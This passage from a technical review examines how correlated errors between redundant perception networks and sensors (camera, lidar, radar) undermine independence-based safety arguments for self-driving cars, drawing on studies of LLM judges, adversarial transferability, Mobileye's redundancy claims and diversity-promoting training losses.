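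In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured error correlation directly. They had language models judge which of two responses to a question was better, then compared the verdicts with reference labels. In the table, the joint failure rate for a pair of models is calculated from their average accuracy and error correlation, ρ.

| Judges | Accuracy | ρ | Two judges both wrong | Compared with independence |
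|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | about 16% | 1.4 times |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | about 6% | 4 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | about 5% | 7 times |

The most accurate judges had the most correlated errors, even though they came from three different companies, but they also failed together least often. A higher ρ means the second judge adds less to the first, but the pair can still be the safest one available.

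Whether the same holds for perception networks depends partly on what each study measured. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers. This measure matters when networks confuse one class with another, because two matching errors can outvote a correct answer. It isn't meaningful for misses, because two networks that miss the same pedestrian have made the same error by definition. Hossain's judges had only two possible answers, so their ρ is closer to what a safety engineer needs.

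Knight and Leveson's conjecture about testing and the growing weight of wrong labels are both reasons to expect the pattern in perception. Jiang's networks also had more similar features when trained on 45,000 images than on 10,000.

But the link with accuracy is not clear-cut even for language models. On a second dataset, the three Gemini models had about the same accuracy and ρ as the small open ones, while the three models from different companies were slightly more accurate (71% against 65%) and had a ρ of 0.60. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause. Adjusting for how hard each question was for the small models hardly changed the correlation, and the form of preference training they tested did not raise it.

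Two other findings suggest that the correlation between models' errors depends on how the models become more accurate. The average ρ between large and small judges was only 0.07. On Geirhos's sketches, CLIP and another network trained on hundreds of millions of images made errors more like people's than like those of standard networks. Two perception channels that improve by learning from the same recordings and labels will probably share more and more of their remaining errors. The language-model results are only weak evidence that this would also happen if each channel improved with its own data.

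Pairing a strong channel with a weak one to get a low ρ does not solve the problem. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six large ones, ρ fell from 0.44 to 0.19, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best judges on their own.

### Images altered to fool one network

An attacker with a copy of a network can compute a small change to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the network give a wrong answer. Such images often fool other networks too, including some the attacker has never seen. This is called transferability, and researchers measure it with the transfer rate, the share of images made to fool network A that also fool network B.

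The shared-features explanation is that the attack removes or fakes a cue, so any network that relies on that cue goes wrong too. Geirhos and colleagues point out that easy transfer would fit their shortcut hypothesis, but they did not test this. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy offered another explanation, that neural networks behave almost like linear functions, in which many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output, and that networks trained for the same task end up resembling the same linear function. Attacks may also transfer simply because a large enough change makes an image hard for any network, as fog would. This can be tested with random noise of the same strength, which should then do as much harm as the attack.

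The remedy depends on why errors transfer. If the networks rely on the same cues, a developer should change the training data. If the cause is that the networks are nearly linear, new data may help less than using a network that computes a different kind of function.

A transfer rate resembles P(B fails given A fails), which determines how much a second channel helps on the road, but it is measured on inputs chosen by an attacker. An attack that transfers shows that the failure sets F_A and F_B overlap and that someone can find inputs in the overlap. The rate of joint failure on the road depends on how often traffic and weather produce such inputs, and they hardly ever produce an image with a carefully calculated pattern of tiny changes. Two networks could therefore have a transfer rate of 100% and still rarely fail together on natural inputs.

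Attacks may rarely transfer between two networks that still make the same errors. For example, two detectors trained without any images of wheelchair users might need quite different pixel changes to fool them, yet both could miss the same person in a wheelchair. Results in Geirhos's study are consistent with this. ResNet-50 networks that Microsoft researchers had trained to resist attacks failed on much the same sketches as ordinary networks, and the more strongly they had been trained against attacks, the worse they coped with random distortions. Low transfer between two networks, which some training methods aim for, is therefore not evidence that they fail independently in normal driving.

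A high transfer rate gives a developer reason to suspect that two networks depend on the same cues, which is worth checking on natural images, but it does not provide a value of ρ. Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities is not valid under attack, because the inputs are not random. An attacker with copies of both channels can look for one change that fools both, so a low transfer rate offers little protection against such an attacker.

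### Three traffic-sign networks under attack

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) tested whether voting protects against altered images. They trained AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 on the same German traffic signs and combined their outputs in several ways. If all three networks disagreed, the majority vote used AlexNet's answer. The weighted vote gave more influence to networks that had made fewer dangerous mistakes, and the weighted soft vote did the same with the networks' probabilities instead of their final answers.

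The table gives accuracy on about 6,300 test signs, using the weaker of the two strengths the researchers tried for each attack. Severe errors are those that could cause a serious accident, such as reading a 30 km/h limit as 80.

| | Unaltered | One-step attack | Repeated attack | Severe errors under repeated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.3% | 93.0% | 46.9% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.3% | 96.5% | 56.8% | 195 |
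| EfficientNetB0 | 98.2% | 97.3% | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.9% | 97.7% | 61.7% | 338 |
| Weighted vote | 98.2% | 97.8% | 60.7% | 62 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.4% | 98.2% | 62.2% | 48 |

Gao and colleagues compare the voting systems with AlexNet alone, the weakest of the three networks. Under the repeated attack, the gain over AlexNet is about 15 points, but the weighted soft vote gains 5 points over VGG16, the best single network under that attack.

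Even that is probably too generous. EfficientNetB0 has 0.573 of the total reported weight, more than the other two networks together, so the weighted vote always repeats its answer. On unaltered signs, the two have the same accuracy and number of errors. Under attack, however, the weighted vote scores 60.7% and EfficientNetB0 alone 55.5%, which should be impossible if both received the same altered images. The paper does not state which network the attacks were made against, and the single networks and the voting systems probably received different altered images. The fairest comparison is therefore between the weighted soft vote and the weighted vote, which gives EfficientNetB0's answers on the images used to test the voting systems. The soft vote is 1.5 points more accurate and makes 48 severe errors instead of 62. On ArTS, a second collection of signs, it is 1.4 points more accurate, and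 severe errors fall from 49 to 15.

The voting rule affected severe errors more than accuracy. The majority vote produced 338 severe errors and the weighted vote produced 62, probably because the majority vote passed many disputed signs to AlexNet.

The experiment does not provide a transfer rate because nobody can tell which network the altered images targeted. The majority vote is always right when two of the three networks are, so at least two must have misread every sign it got wrong. Joint failure therefore occurred on at least 2% of unaltered signs and at least 38% of signs under the repeated attack.

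## Different sensors as a source of independence

The networks compared so far learned from images, and they probably shared errors because those images had so much in common. A developer can make channels differ more by giving each one a different kind of sensor. A camera records light from the scene. A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. A radar does the same with radio waves, and the shift in their frequency also shows how fast an object is approaching.

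Cameras, lidars and radars measure different physical quantities, so a condition that stops one from working should leave the others working. Darkness blinds a camera but not a lidar, which supplies its own light, and fog that hides a pedestrian from a camera hardly weakens a radar signal. If channels fail mainly because of poor sensor signals, and share nothing after the sensor, a camera channel and a radar channel should fail together no more often than they would by chance.

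In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the claim is that the covariance between the two channels' difficulty is about zero. A condition adds joint failures beyond those expected under independence only if it makes the task harder for both channels. Suppose a camera channel misses one pedestrian in 100 at night and one in a million by day, while a radar channel misses one in 10,000 at any hour. Because the radar's miss rate is the same day and night, the two channels miss the same pedestrian no more often than expected under independence, however bad the camera gets at night. A lidar may even work slightly better at night, when no sunlight interferes with its echoes, so its covariance with a camera could be negative.

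### Conditions that weaken several sensors

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), writing for Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that different sensors can fail independently. They write that radar works well in bad weather but can make errors over irrelevant metal objects, which are unlikely to affect a camera. Independence is harder to establish for camera and lidar because fog, heavy rain and snow affect both, but they argue that the two make different mistakes. The camera misses objects, while the lidar reports objects that are not there because particles in the air reflect its pulses. They do not count a miss by one and a false alarm by the other as a joint failure.

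A lidar can make up for what a camera misses in fog only if it does not miss the same objects. Fog droplets reflect part of each laser pulse back early, so less light reaches a distant pedestrian and the echo is weaker. In thick fog, a lidar channel may therefore raise false alarms nearby and also miss the distant pedestrians that the camera cannot see. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) lists rain as a possible influence on detection distance because droplets weaken the echo. The paper covers BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

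Weather is the easiest shared cause of sensor errors to deal with, because the car can detect it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the car to drive slowly when fog degrades its lidar, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm. In an example by Werling and colleagues, the system detects extreme weather and then either asks the driver to take over or performs a safe manoeuvre itself.

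Distance and obstruction are harder to avoid. A distant pedestrian covers few pixels and returns few laser echoes, so is hard for both channels to detect in any weather. When a parked van hides all but a child's head, a camera and a lidar on the same roof both have only the head in view. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss hidden children as a reason to drive cautiously where the view is blocked, but leave obstruction out of their argument for independent errors.

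Radar and lidar can also share a weakness with stationary objects. According to Werling and colleagues, the algorithms for both sometimes struggle to tell these objects from the background, so both may miss a stopped car. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of obstacles are stationary, that the radar channel misses 2% of these and the lidar channel 1%, and that each misses one in 100,000 of the rest. Suppose also that the two channels' misses are independent within each group. Overall, the radar channel misses about one obstacle in 4,800 and the lidar channel one in 9,100. If their misses were independent across all obstacles, both would miss the same obstacle about once in 43 million. Instead, both miss about one in 500,000, almost 90 times as many.

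Werling and colleagues deal with this by estimating each channel's failures separately for each hazardous scenario, such as a car that has stopped partly in the lane. The object is always stationary in that scenario, so this can no longer make the failures coincide. The difficulty of detecting it still varies. In their example, the distance at which every channel detects the stopped car depends on its angle, how much of it is visible and the approaching car's speed. They represent these influences in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects that gives each effect a probability distribution for every combination of its causes. They advise keeping even a weak influence if it acts on several channels.

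The method covers only the shared causes that the engineers thought of and could reproduce on a test track. For other shared causes, Werling and colleagues concede that different sensor principles reduce the influence of common factors but do not eliminate it, and that the strength of the remaining dependence is hard to estimate because failures are rare.

### Failures after the sensor

Using sensors that rely on different physics protects against poor signals but not against errors of interpretation, which are the main worry with learned channels. When a lidar channel misses a stopped car, for example, the sensor may well have received the echoes and the algorithm mistaken them for background. A lidar network trained without overturned lorries may receive thousands of clean echoes from one and still not match them to any of its classes, and a camera network with the same gap in its training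 data may fail on the same lorry.

A lidar measures distance directly, so an algorithm can use it to report that something solid is in the way without recognising the object. But a network trained only to find cars, cyclists and pedestrians also learns to ignore everything else that returns an echo, such as walls and bushes. The lidar channel therefore has this advantage only if it reports obstacles of any kind.

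Even a few joint failures matter. If two identical channels fail together on one input in 10,000, and giving one of them a different sensor removes 99% of these joint failures, they still fail together 100 times as often as independent channels with the same individual failure rate.

Several ordinary development practices can add shared causes:

- **Recordings.** If one fleet records all the sensors at once and the developer trains every channel on those drives, all the channels lack the same scenes. The channels in the example by Werling and colleagues learn from independent datasets to make this less likely.
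- **Labels and classes.** Annotators may draw boxes in the lidar data and let a program transfer them to the camera images. A pedestrian too far away to return an echo then has no label for either network. Both networks also inherit the same list of classes.
- **Calibration.** The car has to know exactly where each sensor points. If technicians align the camera and radar to the lidar, an error in the lidar's angle can make all three channels place a pedestrian beside the lane instead of in it.

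The BMW example also has such a link. Each channel must decide whether the object it tracks is in the car's own lane, and the lane estimate comes from the camera and map data. A wrong estimate could make the radar and lidar channels ignore a stopped car that both detected. Werling and colleagues leave this uncertainty out of the example for simplicity.

### Approximate independence and a billion test hours

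Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not need the sensors to fail exactly independently. They call two failures one-sided c-approximately independent if

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails).

With c = 1, the two channels fail together no more often than they would if their failures were independent, and with c = 5, at most five times as often as that. The condition sets only an upper limit because failing together less often than chance does no harm.

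They propose three subsystems, each with its own technology and its own developers, which decide by majority whether a situation is dangerous. The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. The probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities for the three possible pairs. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, each pair contributes at most cp², so

P(system misses) ≤ 3cp².

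The same holds for false alarms, which gives 6cp² for both kinds of error together.

The bound is meant to reduce the amount of testing needed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents at one per million hours of human driving and want a machine to be a thousand times safer. Showing this directly takes about a billion hours of recordings, as much as 3.3 million cars drive in a year. With c = 1, the system reaches the target if each subsystem makes each of the two kinds of error at most once in about 77,000 hours. They therefore conclude that on the order of 100,000 hours per subsystem would be enough.

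Moderate dependence weakens the argument only slightly, because the hours grow with the square root of c, so c = 10 only roughly triples them. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give no measured value of c, and the physics of the sensors is not enough to determine whether it is closer to 10 or 10,000.

Nor is c a fixed property of a pair of sensors. Dividing the formula for joint failure by p² gives

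c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p ≈ 1 + ρ/p.

At ρ = 0.25 and p = 0.0001, c is about 2,500 and the bound on misses is 0.000075, hardly better than the 0.0001 of a single subsystem. If developers make every subsystem ten times more reliable and ρ stays the same, c rises to 25,000. The table shows how reliable each subsystem must be to reach one error in a billion hours, according to the bound. The test hours needed are of the same order.

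| ρ | Each subsystem may err once in | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77,000 hours | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 113,000 hours | 2 |
| 0.001 | 6 million hours | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 60 million hours | 600,000 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 billion hours | 375 million |

The bound can overstate the system's errors by up to a factor of three, but even so, almost all of the saving is gone at ρ = 0.25.

### Mobileye's two subsystems

Mobileye has designed a product around this argument. An undated page, Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Each subsystem detects everything it needs for driving and builds its own model of the surroundings, and the production car carries both. Mobileye claims that if a system merged the sensor data before building a single model, it would need hundreds of millions of hours of validation data after every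 software update, while its own approach needs tens of thousands. An earlier blog post, Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), gave the figure for a merged system as millions of hours.

Mobileye's design removes some of the shared causes of error. No common network merges the sensor data, and Mobileye runs a separate development fleet for each subsystem. Radar and lidar both have trouble with stationary objects, but because they are in the same subsystem, this lowers that subsystem's reliability without making the camera fail too. Gottschalk and colleagues agree with Mobileye about merged systems, writing that a single network fed by all the sensors can only be tested directly.

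The figure of tens of thousands of hours still requires the failures to be almost perfectly independent. If each subsystem fails once in 30,000 hours, two independent ones fail together once in 900 million hours. If their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.01, they fail together once in about 3 million hours, 300 times as often. In undated slides on combining its systems, Mobileye states that the combined error is of order ε² if each system fails with probability at most ε and these probabilities are independent. The theorem thus assumes independence, and none of these Mobileye documents gives a measured rate of joint failures.

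In the 2020 post, Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. The comparison makes independence seem easier to achieve than it is. Two phones in one pocket mostly run different tasks, but the two subsystems sense the same street at the same moment, so a confusing scene is an input to both.

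Gottschalk and colleagues mainly object that showing the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole car. This objection applies to Mobileye, though they do not name it.

In an example by Werling and colleagues, three sensors miss zero, one and two of the same 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian, respectively. Assuming independence, they calculate from these counts that a 2-out-of-3 system misses about one pedestrian in 90,000. Showing this without the assumption would take about 100,000 encounters. If no two of the three misses coincided, the 1,000 encounters alone support a rate of only about one in 1,000. The remaining factor of roughly 100 comes entirely from the independence assumption. They adopt it only for a "first analysis" and later replace it with the model of shared influences.

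How much independence is needed depends on the safety target. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the time between failures to be at least as long as for human drivers, and requires the developer to eliminate unreasonable risks. If failures are fatal accidents, at the 2017 figure of one per million hours, testing the first requirement directly takes about 3 million hours without a fatality, which a large fleet could drive. Two subsystems with ρ = 0.01 would reach one joint failure in a million hours if each failed about once in 10,000 hours. Ordinary diversity between sensors may therefore be enough to match human drivers, while being a thousand times safer requires almost complete independence.

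### Five views of a handwritten digit

Gottschalk and colleagues tested the effect of different sensors on a small scale with 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits stored as three-dimensional point clouds, with 10,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. They rotated each digit by one of nine angles, 20 degrees apart, and flattened it into an image. They trained five networks, each on images from a different angle. The table compares these networks with five that were all given the same images of handwritten letters. The last row is calculated from the others.

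| | Same images (letters) | Five angles (digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Average ρ between networks | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy of single networks | 91% | 70–82% |
| At least one of the five is right | 96% | 97% |
| All five wrong when an average one is wrong | about 45% | about 12% |

The networks with different views were much worse individually, but at least one of them was right slightly more often. Using different views produced the largest drop in ρ that Gottschalk and colleagues achieved without damaging the networks through special training. All five networks still failed together on about 3% of the digits, roughly 30 times the 0.1% expected from independent networks with the same accuracies.

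Some angles hide the strokes that distinguish one digit from another, so each network makes many errors of its own. These errors may account for part of the drop in ρ, because they lower it without removing any shared errors. All five networks were wrong together on 3% of the digits and 4% of the letters, although digits are normally much easier to recognise. A fair comparison would need five networks that all saw the digits from the same angle, and Gottschalk and colleagues report no such test.

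Viewing angles are also a weak substitute for sensors that work on different physical principles. All five images come from the same cloud of points, so a gap in the cloud, a badly written digit or a wrong label affects every network. Real sensors take separate measurements, which should make their errors less alike. But they also face fog, obstructions and rare objects, which are absent from the experiment and could make their errors more alike. The five angles are more like several cameras around one object than a camera and a radar, and in Nagao and Machida's test, adding four cameras left at least half of a detector's errors in place. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their findings do not directly apply to camera, lidar and radar.

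### Counting joint misses on recorded drives

None of the works above reports how often camera, lidar and radar detectors miss the same object on public driving recordings. To measure this, a researcher could train one detector per sensor, run all three on the same labelled drives, and count the objects that each detector misses and those that both detectors in each pair miss.

Such a count could greatly narrow the range of possible correlations, though it could not establish one of 0.0001. If a radar detector found all of 3,000 separate objects that the camera detector had missed, its miss rate on such objects would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. In the table above, ρ = 0.25 corresponds to 1.5 billion test hours and ρ = 0.001 to 6 million.

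The labels would have to come from people who used all the sensors, or from a better sensor than any in the test. Otherwise, objects that return no laser echoes would go unlabeled, and the lidar's failures to detect them would not be counted. The researcher would also have to report the results separately by distance and by how much of each object was visible, because most of the objects that today's detectors miss are small, distant or half-hidden. The overlap in misses on those objects may differ greatly from the overlap on a nearby pedestrian in plain view, whom a good channel almost never misses.

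## Training networks to fail differently

Developers can also keep the same inputs and change how the networks learn. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far a network's outputs are from the correct answers. For a classifier, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. If the loss also penalizes a network for resembling another, training pushes the two to differ. This is a form of forced diversity, which in Littlewood and Miller's model can make versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

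### Negative correlation learning

Yong Liu and Xin Yao proposed negative correlation learning in 1999. It suits networks that estimate a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian, in a system that uses the average of their estimates. In the form given in *Stochastic Configuration Networks Ensemble for Large-Scale Data Analytics* (2017), network i has the estimate fᵢ, the average is f̄, the correct value is y, and the loss is

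½(fᵢ − y)² + ½λ(fᵢ − f̄) × Σ(fⱼ − f̄), summed over the other networks j.

The second term is negative when network i lies on the opposite side of the average from the others. Deviations from an average always add up to zero, so the sum over the others equals −(fᵢ − f̄), and the loss becomes

½(fᵢ − y)² − ½λ(fᵢ − f̄)².

Training therefore rewards each network for being right and, to a degree set by λ (between 0 and 1), for differing from the average.

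The reward makes sense because the squared error of the networks' average estimate equals their mean squared error minus the mean squared distance of their estimates from that average. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) starts from this identity. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres away and two networks estimate 18 and 24 metres. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10. Each estimate is 3 metres from the average of 21, so the mean squared distance is 9, and the squared error of the average is 10 − 9 = 1.

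Negative correlation learning works for regression because an estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low. *Robust Regression via Deep Negative Correlation Learning* (2019) applies the method to deep networks for the same reason. A missed pedestrian, however, has no opposite error to cancel it. *Efficient Diversity-Driven Ensemble for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls the classic penalties unsuitable for classifiers and describes a variant, AdaBoost.NC, that weights the training examples using only whether each answer was right or wrong.

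### A penalty for sharing a wrong answer

Gottschalk and colleagues designed a penalty for classifiers. For two networks and M training images, it is

J = −(1/M) Σ [ 1(h₁ ≠ y) × log(1 − q₂(h₁)) + 1(h₂ ≠ y) × log(1 − q₁(h₂)) ]

Here h₁ and h₂ are the networks' answers for an image, and q₂(h₁) is the probability that network 2 assigns to network 1's answer. The factor 1(h₁ ≠ y) is 1 if network 1 is wrong and 0 otherwise. The total loss is the networks' cross-entropy plus λJ.

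Suppose the image shows a handwritten Q and network 1 answers O. If network 2 gives O a probability of 60%, the penalty for this image is −log(0.4) = 0.92. If it gives O only 10%, the penalty is 0.11. But network 2 can also avoid the penalty by answering G, which is just as wrong, so with 26 letters J discourages identical wrong answers more than joint failures. When there are only two possible answers, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", networks that are both wrong always give the same answer.

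Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the EMNIST letters with values of λ from 0 to 200. At λ = 200, ρ fell below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. Joint accuracy, the share of images on which at least one network is right, was about 93.5% without the penalty and peaked nearly one percentage point higher at λ = 7.5, where ρ was about 0.5. They also define joint accuracy as the accuracy of the two networks' summed probabilities, but 93.5% fits only the first definition. The table gives the joint failure rates, calculated with the formula for p_system where no experimental values are available.

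| Pair | Error rate of each | ρ | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.8% | 0.71 | 6.5% |
| Moderate penalty | about 10% | about 0.5 | about 5.6% |
| Strong penalty | 28% | 0.3 | 14% |
| Strong penalty, if ρ were 0 | 28% | 0 | 7.8% |

The strong penalty more than halved ρ but also more than doubled the rate of joint failure. Even if it had made the errors independent, the pair would still have failed together more often than the ordinary pair, because the individual networks made so many more errors. To match the ordinary pair's joint failure rate of 6.5%, ρ would have to be at most 0.33 at an error rate of 15% per network, and at most 0.15 at 20%. Above about 25%, ρ would have to be negative.

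ρ is therefore the wrong quantity to minimise. For a 1-out-of-2 system, developers should minimise the joint failure rate while keeping each network's accuracy fixed. When failures are rare, the joint failure rate is roughly ρp, so a penalty that halves ρ helps only if the error rate less than doubles.

The gain at λ = 7.5 came mostly from images on which the networks were unsure. Gottschalk and colleagues again sorted the test images into eight groups by confidence. ρ fell from 0.44 to 0.07 among the least confident letters but stayed at 1.0 among the most confident quarter. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, ρ in the most confident group fell from 1.0 to 0.89. The confident shared errors mostly remained under the penalty, though some may be due to wrong labels, and no training method should remove those.

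### Five networks and the voting rule

With five networks, the penalty is summed over all ten pairs. The table shows averages over 30 runs on the letters for networks trained separately and networks trained under two strengths of the penalty. The last column shows how five independent networks would do if each had an accuracy of 92.45%, the figure Gottschalk and colleagues chose. That column is recalculated from their formula because their printed values do not follow from it.

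| Networks that must be right | Trained separately (ρ = 0.67) | λ = 10 (ρ = 0.53) | λ = 100 (ρ = 0.43) | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 96% | 97% | 93% | 99.9998% |
| At least 2 | 94% | 93% | 78% | 99.98% |
| At least 3 | 92% | 90% | 64% | 99.6% |
| At least 4 | 90% | 85% | 49% | 95.1% |
| All 5 | 85% | 76% | 30% | 67.5% |

The penalty improved accuracy only when one correct answer from the five networks was enough, and then by one point. In a single run, this 1-out-of-5 accuracy peaked at a mean ρ of 0.4 and fell when the networks' errors became less correlated. Majority voting did worse at every penalty strength that lowered ρ appreciably. Gottschalk and colleagues note that a 1-out-of-5 pedestrian detector may be impractical because of its false alarms.

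In the last row, the separately trained networks beat the independent ones, because certainty rises when errors overlap.

At λ = 100, one network kept 91% accuracy while the other four fell to 73%, 60%, 51% and 39%. The weak networks' errors were also more correlated with each other than with the accurate network's errors. The mean ρ fell partly because training had badly degraded some of the channels, so a developer who looked only at the mean would mistake this for an improvement.

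Gottschalk and colleagues also tried a loss that penalised the correlation itself. This made ρ negative but improved the voting results even less. Other losses, meant to produce opposite or independent outputs, made training uncontrollable.

### Ensembles that resist transferred attacks

Other research tries to stop attacks from transferring between networks in an ensemble, a group whose outputs the system combines, usually by averaging their probabilities. If an altered image fools only one network, the others may outweigh it.

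Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, train networks to differ in how they spread probability over the incorrect classes. Their method, ADP, leaves the probability of the correct class alone. They chose this over diversifying the errors themselves, which they expected to reduce accuracy too much because modern networks get nearly all their training images right. For a stop sign, one network might put its remaining probability on "no entry" and another on "give way". An alteration that makes one network read the sign as "no entry" should then be less likely to do the same to the other.

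For each image, ADP removes the correct class from each network's list of probabilities and scales the remaining list to length 1. The lists become the columns of a matrix M̃, and the diversity is ED = det(M̃ᵀM̃). For two networks this is 1 − cos²φ, where φ is the angle between the two lists. It is 0 if the networks spread the remaining probability in the same way and 1 if they spread it over different classes. The training loss is

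(sum of the networks' cross-entropies) − α × (entropy of the average prediction) − β × log ED.

Without the entropy term, training could reduce the remaining probability to zero. Pang and colleagues prove that the best solution would then be the same as with no diversity term.

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts with ordinary training, then trains each network in repeated rounds on images that fool the others.

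1. Take two training images at random, say a cat x_s and a dog x.
2. For each network j, search for a slightly altered cat z that produces nearly the same output as the dog in one of the network's layers. That is, minimise ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖² while changing no pixel of the cat by more than ε. The result x′ⱼ still looks like a cat, but network j tends to classify it as a dog.
3. Train every other network i to label x′ⱼ as a cat, using the loss Σ −log qᵢ(cat | x′ⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i.

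Their first version of the loss maximised the difference between networks. That difference has no upper limit, so training could diverge, and they replaced it with the loss in step 3. The new loss is useful beyond attacks because it rewards a network for being right where another is wrong, which is what a backup channel is for, and not just for being different.

*DVERGE* tested three small networks on CIFAR-10. Only 3% to 6% of the altered images that fooled one network also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for networks trained with ADP, so ADP had not stopped attacks from transferring. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) had chosen to retest ADP because attacks built on a stand-in network should fail if ADP did stop transfer.

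An older method makes the networks' loss gradients point in different directions. The loss gradient is the direction in which changing the pixels increases the loss fastest, so attackers follow it. *TRS* (2021) proves that different gradients are not enough. Two networks' decision boundaries, the lines where their answers change, can run very close together while crossing at right angles almost everywhere, like two fine zigzags. A small step then takes an image across both. *TRS* therefore adds two penalties to the loss, one for the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and one for lack of smoothness, meaning how sharply a gradient changes between nearby images. In its tests on three image collections, the resulting ensembles resisted attacks much better than ensembles trained with six earlier methods, including ADP and DVERGE.

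These defences do not have a good record against determined attackers. Yang and colleagues report that Florian Tramèr and others, using attacks designed for each defence, found earlier diverse ensembles still highly vulnerable. Yang's group calls its own ensemble's resistance "still quite low" when the attacker has full access to all the networks, since DVERGE moves the weak points apart without removing them. Also training each network on images altered to fool it helped against such attackers but reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

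The low transfer rates are also weak evidence about driving without an attacker, because the tests leave out every image that any of the networks misclassified before alteration. Yang and colleagues measured their rates on 1,000 images that every network had classified correctly before the alteration, and the definition of transferability in *TRS* has the same condition.

### Making networks disagree on unlabelled images

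In some training sets, a network can label every image correctly by using either a shortcut, such as the grass behind a cow, or the cow's shape. These two rules give different answers only on unusual images. Two methods from 2022 therefore train networks to match the labels on the training images and to disagree with each other on a second, unlabeled set of images from outside the training distribution.

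*Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes the goal as spreading the networks over all the rules that fit the training data, so that at least one network is close to the rule that works elsewhere. In the version in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), the loss is the average cross-entropy of all the networks on the labelled images plus a penalty for agreement on the unlabelled ones. Suppose two networks give probabilities a and b that an image contains a pedestrian. One such penalty is −log(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)), where the expression inside the logarithm is the probability that answers drawn from the two networks differ. The penalty is 3.9 if both networks give 99%, and 0.02 if one gives 99% and the other 1%.

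Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train networks that fit the labelled data but differ on images from a new setting, then use extra information, such as a few labels from that setting, to choose one. This improved accuracy on several benchmarks in which the test data differed from the training data. But the method selects only one network, and redundancy requires two good ones.

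Keeping both networks causes a problem if they disagree on every unlabelled image, because one of them then reports a pedestrian in each. A 1-out-of-2 system would never miss a pedestrian on these images, but it would raise a false alarm on every image without one (100% coverage, zero certainty). Because the images have no labels, the penalty discourages shared right answers as much as shared mistakes. If ordinary networks are both right on 900 of 1,000 unusual scenes, making them disagree everywhere makes one of them wrong on each of those 900. The method is therefore worth using only on images that the training data leave ambiguous, and someone has to choose those images.

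### Diversity that training can fake

An alternative to a penalty is to train the ensemble as a whole, by minimising the loss of the networks' average prediction. Jeffares and colleagues found that this worked worse than training each network separately for all eight network designs they tested on ImageNet. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained together. Three DenseNets reached 70.6% separately and 60.8% together.

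They define diversity as the networks' average loss minus the loss of their average prediction, which generalises the identity behind negative correlation learning. They then train on

(1 − β) × (average loss) + β × (loss of the average prediction),

which equals the average loss minus β times the diversity. At β = 0 the networks train separately, and at β = 1 only the combined prediction counts.

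At β = 1, training can raise diversity without making the system better. Suppose two networks both estimate a distance as 20 metres. If training adds 5 metres to one output and subtracts 5 from the other, the average is unchanged and the diversity rises from 0 to 25, yet the two networks still make the same mistakes. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion. The shift does not change the loss at β = 1. When β is above 1, the shift reduces the loss, which can fall without limit, so they advise against values above 1.

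Three tests on four regression datasets support the explanation. As β approached 1, diversity rose sharply, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. Subtracting each network's constant offset, which leaves the average unchanged, eliminated about half of the diversity. Removing a few networks at random raised the error much more than it did for separately trained networks. The last result matters most for safety, because a channel has to work when another one has failed.

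Collusion of this kind depends on averaging. Gottschalk's method keeps each network's own cross-entropy in the loss, as DVERGE does in effect, so a network that moves far from the right answer increases the loss. The uneven accuracies at λ = 100 show that a strong enough penalty can still make individual networks much less accurate. Jeffares and colleagues found that collusion typically appeared only near β = 1 and think partial joint training may be worth pursuing, although their own first attempts to avoid collusion failed. With any of these methods, a developer can detect the problem by testing each channel alone on images not used in training.

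### Penalties and large networks

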